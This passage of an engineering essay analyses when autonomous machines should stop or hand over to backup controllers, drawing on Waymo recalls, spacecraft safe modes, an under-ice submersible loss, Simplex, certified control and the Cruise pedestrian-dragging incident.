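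In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced one cause to a feature designed to make stops less disruptive by keeping its cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove off while its lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this problem before. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to this behaviour but no collisions. It updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025 and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

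Waiting here would delay the car by perhaps a minute, while driving on could kill a child, so even a tiny probability of harm should keep the car still. The feature instead overrode the stop because the car was blocking the bus. The latch in a shutdown box prevents this kind of mistake. A driving program needs a similar rule that code meant to save time or clear the road cannot end a stop that the safety rules require.

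The update may not have been enough. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. Both accounts can be true if the first fix left some causes in place and later updates dealt with them. Citations also undercount violations, because a car is cited only if someone sees or films it.

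On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this defect, in which a car "may slow but not stop" on faster roads, and covers 3,791 vehicles. Stopping on a fast road is risky, and slowing down instead works when lower speed reduces the harm, as it does with a pedestrian. It works much less well when water can make the car lose control at any speed.

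Until it had a permanent fix, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Keeping a car in the depot during a storm loses the company some fares, whereas a car that stops on a fast, wet road may cause a crash. Under the stopping rule, the company should therefore cancel a journey before it starts at a much lower probability of harm than it would need to stop the same car halfway through.

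Waymo paused service on whole groups of roads several times in 2026. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. It also paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami because cars were driving into construction zones. Managers ordered these pauses, which had no connection to hardware shutdowns, and the main loss was abandoned journeys.

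The filing for the construction-zone recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 events. Six cars passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April, and seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Some had not recognised the construction zone. Others had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which is an error in weighing risks. Better perception fixes only the first problem, because a car can recognise a closed lane and still enter it.

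The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software improved recognition, gave construction zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down if they might already be in a construction zone. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, 37 days after it imposed the restriction.

The remedy failed within five months, when three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, but the patrol kept it behind them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold back traffic while crews clear debris or an accident ahead.

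On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department's spokesman attributed the order to "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and said that the attempt to pass the patrol cars had contributed. In both incidents, the cars kept going when they should have slowed down, held back or stopped. The DMV did not use the words "failing to stop", however, and a car that enters a closed lane has made a mistake about its route as well as its speed.

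Waymo suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as in its two Californian freeway markets, according to Kelety (2026), *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The company stressed that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. Three entries into construction zones without a crash are very weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crash in up to 63% of such entries. With workers on foot in the closed lanes, a far lower crash risk would justify keeping the cars off freeways.

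Waymo issued two more recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says they covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* links this second recall to a collision in which a Waymo had been following an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. A person would normally assume that the last instruction still applied. A designer can write the same rule into the software for stop signals, so that losing sight of the officer does not release a car that the officer has told to stop.

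The San Francisco outage and the freeway incidents therefore call for opposite changes. Making the cars more cautious everywhere would have lengthened the queue of confirmation requests, but more of them would have driven past school buses if they had been more decisive everywhere. Each limit has to reflect the harm stopping would do in the situation where it applies.

### Spacecraft and safe mode

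Nobody can collect a stranded spacecraft the way a robotaxi company collects a stranded car. A spacecraft's usual stopped state, safe mode, keeps it functioning while engineers on Earth work out what went wrong. For most of a long flight, this means losing a few days of measurements, but the loss is much greater if the spacecraft is about to do something it cannot repeat.

In October 2016, NASA's Juno probe was about 13 hours from a close pass over Jupiter when a program that monitored software performance restarted the main computer. Juno entered safe mode and switched off its instruments. The probe was unharmed, but it collected no science data on that pass and had to wait 53 days for the next one.

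The New Horizons probe went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its only chance to fly past Pluto, because its main computer was overloaded. Radio signals took about four and a half hours to travel each way, so sending a command and getting a reply took about nine hours. The team restored normal operation by 7 July. For the days around the flyby, they put the probe into an "encounter mode", in which the computer would respond to most faults by recovering and resuming its schedule instead of stopping to wait for instructions from Earth.

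The stopping rule explains this choice. Suppose safe mode during the cruise reduces the mission's remaining value by 0.1%, and an ignored fault could destroy the probe. Safe mode is then worthwhile whenever the chance of losing the probe exceeds 0.1%. If safe mode during the flyby would reduce the mission's value by 80%, that chance has to exceed 80%. Very few faults are that likely to be fatal, so it makes sense to disable most of the triggers for a few days.

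Engineers face a similar choice when a spacecraft must fire its engine at a set time to enter orbit. The NEAR probe, on its way to the asteroid Eros, began such a burn on 20 December 1998. The jolt of ignition exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration, and the onboard software shut the engine down within seconds. This was a false trip, because the engine was working properly and the limit was too low.

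The stop then made things worse, because the prepared abort sequence lacked a command and the probe lost its stable orientation. It was out of contact for about 27 hours and used about 29 kilograms of propellant. NEAR survived but flew past Eros, and did not enter orbit until February 2000, 13 months late. Engineers might have prevented the stop by testing the limit against a realistic engine start, and most of the damage by testing the abort sequence as thoroughly as the burn.

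Disabling safe mode is also dangerous, as Clementine's stuck thrusters showed. The mission team can reduce the danger by disabling only some triggers. During an orbit-entry burn, for example, they might ignore a brief sideways jolt and a failed camera but keep an independent limit on how long the engine can fire. They also need a way to restore the triggers if no command arrives from Earth, such as a timer that re-enables them after the manoeuvre.

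### Aborting a dive under ice

In an emergency, an underwater vehicle in open water can drop a weight and float to the surface, but under an ice shelf hundreds of metres thick, the same response pins it against the ice, where nobody can reach it and it may be unable to continue.

The British research vehicle Autosub2 was lost beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica in February 2005. An inquiry could not determine the cause, but considered an unintended abort and a loss of power among the likelier explanations. The vehicle is still under the ice, so the cause will probably never be known.

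Suppose a vehicle travels 25 kilometres under the ice and back at 1.5 metres per second, which puts it out of reach for 9.3 hours. If its abort system trips falsely once every 500 hours on average, the chance of losing a healthy vehicle to a false abort is about 1.8% on one such dive and 31% over 20.

Aborting under the ice does little good even when the fault is real, because a vehicle that drops its weight floats up against the ice and is almost certainly lost. Suppose the vehicle detects a failing battery cell at the furthest point, and there is a 5% chance that the fault will disable it before it gets back to open water. Turning round is the better choice, and would be even if the chance of breaking down on the way back were 90%.

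The designer should therefore disarm the weight release before the vehicle goes under the ice and re-arm it afterwards. A false trip can strand the vehicle under the ice if the release is still armed, and a vehicle that breaks down in open water may sink if the release was never re-armed. A timer could re-arm the release some hours after the planned return. By then, a vehicle still under the ice would probably be lost anyway, but one drifting in open water could still be saved.

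Turning round is much more demanding than dropping a weight. The vehicle needs power, propulsion, steering and a good estimate of its own position for another 4.6 hours, and a fault in the main controller may have disabled steering and position estimation.

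## Monitors that do more than stop

An underwater vehicle that turns back under the ice needs something to steer it home, and the main controller may be the part that failed. Designers can add a backup controller, a simpler program that takes over and either moves the machine somewhere safe or keeps it working at a reduced level. Every sensor, motor and line of code the backup needs then becomes part of the trusted base.

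For a road vehicle such as the campus shuttle, the additions grow quickly:

| Response to a fault | What it adds to the trusted base |
|---|---|
| Cut power and let springs apply the brakes | Watchdog or monitor, relays, brakes |
| Brake under control, then cut power | A timer, and the motor drive if the distance matters |
| Brake while following the lane | Steering motor, its power supply, a measurement of lane position |
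| Pull over | Detection of people and obstacles, a map of stopping places, a path planner |
| Continue at low speed | A second version of nearly everything in the main controller |

The first two responses need no knowledge of the surroundings. To pull over, the backup has to recognise what is beside the vehicle, and nobody knows how to specify that task exactly.

### Simplex and the recovery region

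The best-known design for handing over control is the Simplex architecture. Jackson and colleagues credit it to Lui Sha and others, citing Sha's 2001 article *Using simplicity to control complexity*. It runs two controllers side by side, one that performs well but is hard to verify and one that is simple and conservatively engineered. The designer defines a safe region, made up of every collision-free state within the machine's operating limits. The recovery region is the part of the safe region from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. The high-performance controller drives until the machine reaches the edge of the recovery region, where a switch hands control to the simple one.

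Jackson and colleagues give the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight controller is complex, and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. Aviation also has a standard practice for this arrangement, ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for drones. Engineers who follow it surround a complex function with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, and call the result run-time assurance.

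A vehicle approaching a barrier shows how to find the edge of the recovery region. The backup controller can only brake, so the edge is the stopping distance from the earlier formula, with t now covering only the brakes' build-up. At speed v, deceleration a and distance x from the barrier, the vehicle can stop in time if

x ≥ v·t + v² / (2a)

A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second needs 14.5 metres to stop if its brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up and then slow it at 4 metres per second squared.

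Switching at exactly that distance would be too late, because the monitor checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks every T = 0.1 seconds, and a faulty main controller could accelerate at up to A = 2 metres per second squared between checks. The vehicle must still be recoverable at the next check, so the monitor should leave the main controller in charge only if

x ≥ v·T + A·T² / 2 + v′·t + v′² / (2a), where v′ = v + A·T

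| Speed | Edge of the recovery region | Distance at which to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4.1 m | 4.9 m |
| 10 m/s | 14.5 m | 16.1 m |
| 15 m/s | 31.1 m | 33.4 m |

The vehicle passes the first test when it is travelling at 10 metres per second, 15 metres from the barrier. A tenth of a second later, it may be 14 metres away and need just over 15 metres to stop.

If the monitor used a single fixed distance for speeds up to 15 metres per second, it would have to intervene at 33.4 metres even when the vehicle was moving slowly. The formula lets a slow vehicle get much closer, but the trusted base must then include the speed and distance sensors. If the distance reading can be 1 metre too long, the designer must add 1 metre to every figure in the last column.

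Once the vehicle has slowed, the main controller can take over again and continue the journey. The threshold for returning control should lie well inside the recovery region, or the two controllers may swap several times a second. As with watchdog trips, the monitor should count the handovers and stop the vehicle permanently after a few.

A monitor can also check a complete plan before the machine begins it. *Planning to Stop* (2026) describes one such method, gatekeeper, which verifies a proposed trajectory together with a safe backup. The paper's own guarantee covers a movement of limited length and holds only if the controller carries out the approved plan, so a separate box still has to catch a controller that deviates from it.

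### A drone steered back from the boundary

The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the TACE Watchdog so that test ranges could test unproven drone software. It is a full monitor rather than a timer, despite its name. It sits between that software and the drone's autopilot and controls which program may send commands to the autopilot.

When a drone leaves its permitted area, the Watchdog described in *Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog* (Lowman and Van Besien, 2017) cuts off the software under test and switches on a path planner, which flies the drone back towards the middle of the range. Once the drone is inside the boundary, the Watchdog switches the planner off and the drone loiters until the test resumes. If the drone comes too close to another aircraft, an obstacle-avoidance program takes over instead.

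Safeguard's warning stage leaves the response to the autopilot, whereas the TACE Watchdog sends it commands. Both need a working autopilot to save the drone. The TACE Watchdog would therefore probably not have saved the Tarot drone, whose autopilot was already failing to hold position.

A monitor with several responses also has to choose between them. The first version of the Watchdog used a method from NASA's solar probe that assumes at most one fault at a time, but a drone can cross its boundary and approach another aircraft at the same time. Lowman and Van Besien therefore developed a version in which each state, such as "boundary violation" or "loitering", has a logical condition. Several states can be active at once, and about once a second the program works out which is most urgent and acts on it.

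During early testing, the Watchdog issued no command and left a simulated aircraft adrift because none of the conditions was true. Lowman and Van Besien's simple example model has the same kind of gap. If a drone crosses the boundary and then gets too close to another aircraft, the listed commands switch on both the path planner and the obstacle avoidance. When both dangers have passed, no state is active, because every remaining condition requires at least one of those programs to be off. The model has two dangers and three programs, each either on or off, which makes 32 combinations, and four of them have no active state. All four can be found by hand in a few minutes, but a larger model needs an automatic check. Lowman and Van Besien proposed proving that at least one state is always active, but had not yet done so.

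The laboratory demonstrated TACE at two American test ranges between 2014 and 2016. But the takeovers that Lowman and Van Besien show are simulations, so they are weak evidence of how well the Watchdog recovers a real aircraft.

### Can a simple monitor judge a road?

On a road, the hardest part of the recovery condition is measuring x. Jackson and colleagues point out that Simplex duplicates the controller but not the software that interprets the sensors. If that software misses a pedestrian, neither controller receives any information about the pedestrian.

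Fixing this by giving the monitor its own, simpler perception runs into the three-way conflict described earlier, between being verifiable, tolerant and sensitive. In Jackson and colleagues' snow example, a monitor brakes when more than a certain share of its laser points come from closer than the stopping distance. If a motorcycle accounts for 8% of the points and heavy snow for 12%, any threshold low enough to make the car brake for the motorcycle also makes it brake for the snow.

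They find the same conflict in existing systems. Automatic emergency braking is simple, but it may act too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping safe distances, can be both tolerant and sensitive but relies on the car's full perception software.

Richmond (2020), in *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote that a classic monitor "cannot" achieve all three properties. The later paper, which she co-wrote, says only that this "seems" to be true. The weaker wording is better because the argument depends on an unproven assumption that perception good enough to avoid both kinds of error must be complicated.

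Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Sha, tested a simpler kind of perception in *Perception Simplex*. They reasoned that a monitor needs to know only that an obstacle is there and how far away, not what kind of object it is. They used an existing geometric algorithm that follows laser points outwards along the ground and looks for a sudden change in slope. Because the algorithm has no learned parts, they could calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at each distance.

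They then ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public data. Of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. They inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none of them. In 153 cases the label was too large or misplaced, and in ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two.

No misses among 7,565 obstacles would normally imply a miss rate below 0.04% at 95% confidence, but many of these are the same object in successive frames. If each of the 16 scenes counts as one independent trial, the result is compatible with a miss in up to 17% of scenes. The monitor's developers also made the final judgement on the 163 doubtful cases.

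The guarantee holds only up to a certain speed, which Bansal and colleagues calculate with the same formula as the earlier stopping-distance example. Their simulated car brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared after a delay of 10 milliseconds, and its limit is 17.7 metres per second (64 kilometres per hour). That limit implies that the algorithm can guarantee to detect the back of a car from only about 21 metres away, although the scanner has a range of 100 metres. By their rule of thumb, haze cuts the range to 10 metres, which would lower the limit to about 12 metres per second. Dense fog would cut the range to 1 metre, and there would be no guarantee at any speed, because the algorithm needs a point on the ground in front of the obstacle and the lowest beam meets the ground 3.9 metres away.

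Bansal and colleagues do not report how often the algorithm would brake unnecessarily, and their analysis does not cover the filters that reduce such errors. It also assumes that nothing in the air reflects the beams, which excludes falling snow, so it does not resolve the snow example. The result shows that a simple monitor can be sensitive in clear weather at moderate speeds, but it gives little evidence that the monitor would avoid unnecessary braking.

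The conflict is milder for a slow shuttle. At 5 metres per second, it only has to detect obstacles within about 7 metres, and a false trip on a campus road does little harm.

### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues propose certified control, which leaves perception to the main controller but requires it to supply evidence for its actions. In each cycle, the main controller sends the monitor a certificate containing the action it proposes, a selection of raw sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them. The monitor checks whether the readings justify the action, and blocks or replaces the action if they do not. Finding the evidence may take complex software, but checking it takes only a few comparisons.

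For driving straight ahead, the evidence is a set of laser points. Each point shows that a beam reached it without hitting anything on the way. The monitor makes three checks:

- Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- The points extend to both sides of the lane and to the top and bottom of the space the car needs.
- No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

If the certificate passes, any obstacle within the stopping distance must be small enough to fit between the beams, because a larger one would have blocked a beam. In snow, the main controller leaves out the points it classifies as snowflakes, and the monitor does not rely on that classification being correct. Snowflakes are scattered, so the remaining points are still dense enough for the certificate to pass. If the main controller leaves out a real obstacle, the missing points leave a hole, and the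 monitor rejects the certificate.

Jackson and colleagues' formula underestimates how tall an object the monitor could miss. Suppose rows of points are at most 20 centimetres apart, points within a row are at most 10 centimetres apart, and any point may lie up to 3 centimetres above or below its row. Under the formula, the monitor will catch anything wider than 10 centimetres and taller than 23. But points in one row can lie 3 centimetres too high while points in the row below lie 3 centimetres too low, so an object up to 26 centimetres tall could fit between them. Their computer-checked proof covers only gaps along a single line, so it could not reveal the error. A designer can correct the formula by counting the deviation twice.

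The group tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates when confetti was falling but the way ahead was clear. When the group altered the main controller so that it wrongly filtered out the cables, the monitor rejected the certificate and prevented the unsafe movement. These trials show that the idea works but do not measure rates of false or missed trips.

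The monitor had 32 lines of code, which the group proved correct by hand. The software that produced the certificates had 2,162 lines, of which 2,064 belonged to two general-purpose libraries and 98 were specific to the task. Including the libraries in the comparison is fair because a conventional monitor that filtered snow in the same way would have them in its trusted base.

The car's scanner did not sign its readings, which the design requires to stop the main controller from inventing them. The group did measure how long this would take. Signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with a shared secret key and 506 milliseconds with RSA, a common public-key method that would be far too slow here. The signature should also cover the time of the reading, or a frozen controller could keep submitting genuine points from when the road was clear.

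Certified control also has limits that signing would not remove. The monitor cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall pole thin enough to fit between the points. A bug that prevents the main controller from producing a valid certificate causes a false trip, even on an empty road. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands cannot provide the evidence a certificate needs. Richmond claims only a "reasonable compromise" between the three properties, which matches the evidence better than the later paper's claim to achieve them together.

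It is also unclear how far the idea extends beyond laser scanners. Jackson and colleagues designed a certificate for lane markings but had not verified its code. The monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) was an attempt to apply the method to railways, and it describes the method's use for recognising signs and objects as uncertain. Signs are harder because no simple physical fact about an image, comparable to an unbroken laser beam, shows what a sign means.

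### Two unfinished prototypes

Recent prototypes have made more progress on detecting faults than on responding to them. Moller, Neher and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built a supervisor that checks each planned path on a separate processor (*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, 2025). It rejects any path that would require more acceleration or a tighter turn than the car can manage. It also has a timer that restarts only when a valid path arrives, which is a stricter condition than in a watchdog that restarts on any pulse.

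In a run of 800 paths, each check on the slower processor took 1.10 milliseconds on average and 1.20 at most. A faster desktop computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds but once took 1.53. The slower processor is the better choice because even the longest check must meet the safety deadline. Both maximum times are far below the 100-millisecond response time that Moller and colleagues use as their benchmark. Their bigger timing problem was that network messages between the computers sometimes arrived late under heavy load.

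The supervisor was run on recorded paths and did not control a vehicle. When Moller and colleagues inserted gaps between the paths, the supervisor detected them and logged a warning, but there was no backup controller to take over. It also did not check for collisions, so it would have accepted a path that hit a pedestrian as long as the path was smooth and on time. They plan to add a simple collision check, but it would use the main software's list of objects, so the supervisor would still miss anything not on that list.

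Aslam, Habib and colleagues at Clausthal University of Technology fitted two monitors to a Volkswagen ID.3 (*Connected Dependability Cage*, 2026). The first compares the outputs of several perception programs within a zone around the car, and the zone grows with speed. If a program disagrees with the majority, the design excludes it and lets the car continue with the others. If the second monitor finds a scene unlike the training data, the car should switch to a simpler perception program with no learned parts.

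Each monitor was tested once in a car park. In the first test, a box with a poster of a car on it stood in the road. The camera program classified it as a truck, the laser program did not recognise a vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. With only two programs, there was no majority to show which was right, so stopping was the only safe response. The car would have needed a third program to continue by majority vote, but three programs trained on similar data may all make the same mistake.

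In the second test, a person lay in the car's path, and the monitor stopped the car because the posture was unfamiliar. The group then added the recording to the training data and repeated the scene. This time the perception program recognised the person, and the monitor did not stop the car. Aslam and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it is one if the main controller reliably brakes for the person it now recognises. But if the controller fails to brake, the monitor no longer stops the car in that situation. The monitor is itself a learned model, so nobody can verify it the way Jackson and colleagues verified their 32 lines.

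Both tests ended in an emergency stop. Aslam and colleagues had not yet tested the switch to the simpler perception program, which would let the car continue. They planned to test it on public roads.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which was General Motors' robotaxi company at the time. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 3.4 metres per second. She was severely injured.

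Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and published Exponent's report in January 2024. Exponent found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software had also lost track of the pedestrian, so it did not detect that she was under the car. The car pulled over because that was its programmed response to a side impact.

The car had already come to a suitable stop before it pulled over. A latch that held it there until someone had checked around and underneath it would have prevented the dragging. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

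Pulling over is still sometimes the right choice, as the cost of stopping in a fast lane shows. Suppose that stopping in the lane leads to a serious accident 0.5% of the time. Pulling over does so 0.1% of the time if perception is working, but 5% of the time if it is not. If s is the share of trips in which perception has failed, pulling over is safer when

0.1 × (1 − s) + 5 × s < 0.5

which gives s < 8.2%. The percentages are invented, but they show why the same response cannot suit every trip. A low battery says little about perception, so s is small and the car should pull over. After an unexpected collision, perception has quite possibly just failed, and the car should stay where it is. On a quiet road where stopping leads to an accident only 0.05% of the time, pulling over is worse even with perfect perception.

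### Choosing between a stop, a backup and both

A designer can choose between these arrangements in six steps:

1. Check whether the stopped state is safe everywhere the machine will go. If it is, fit a shutdown box and leave out the backup. This suits the campus shuttle once its route avoids the level crossing.

2. If stopping is unsafe in some places, try changing the route, the speed or the hours of operation first. This usually costs less than proving that a backup works.

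3. For the places that remain, choose the smallest movement that ends somewhere safe to stop. Braking along the lane is better than pulling over, and pulling over is better than finishing the journey. List everything the movement needs, and keep the backup only if someone can show that each part on the list works.

4. Go through the faults that could trigger the backup, and check whether each might also disable something it needs. A backup that steers with the main camera is useful after a planner crash but not after a camera fault. If a fault casts doubt on the backup, go straight to the hardware stop, or stay still if the machine has already stopped.

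5. Put the hardware stop last, and give it limits that it can check without the backup's help. Suppose the backup has to brake a vehicle from 10 metres per second to a standstill in 10 seconds. The box can start its own clock at the handover and lower the permitted speed by 1 metre per second every second. If the wheels turn more than 0.5 metres per second too fast, the box cuts the power and applies the brakes. A backup that freezes at full speed then loses control after half a second, and the box needs only a clock and a wheel sensor to detect it.

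6. Test every handover by disabling the layer above it, including the case in which the main controller and the backup fail together.

The layers also need room between them. Suppose a drone has a steer-back boundary like TACE's inside a power cut like Safeguard's. At 5 metres per second, it travels 5 metres between checks one second apart and another 6.3 metres while slowing to a stop at 2 metres per second squared. The steer-back boundary must therefore be at least 11.3 metres inside the point where Safeguard cuts the power. Safeguard's margin was 25.8 metres at the competition's limits, so the two layers together need 37 metres, plus an allowance for position error. The racetrack chosen for the competition had about 40 metres.

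With both layers in place, the safety case can rest on the hardware stop, as long as stopping is acceptable wherever the backup might fail. The backup reduces how often the hardware stop has to act, and a mistake in the backup's code is less serious because the box can still stop the machine. Where a hardware stop would be dangerous, such as on a level crossing or above a crowd, the backup has to meet the same standard of proof as the box.
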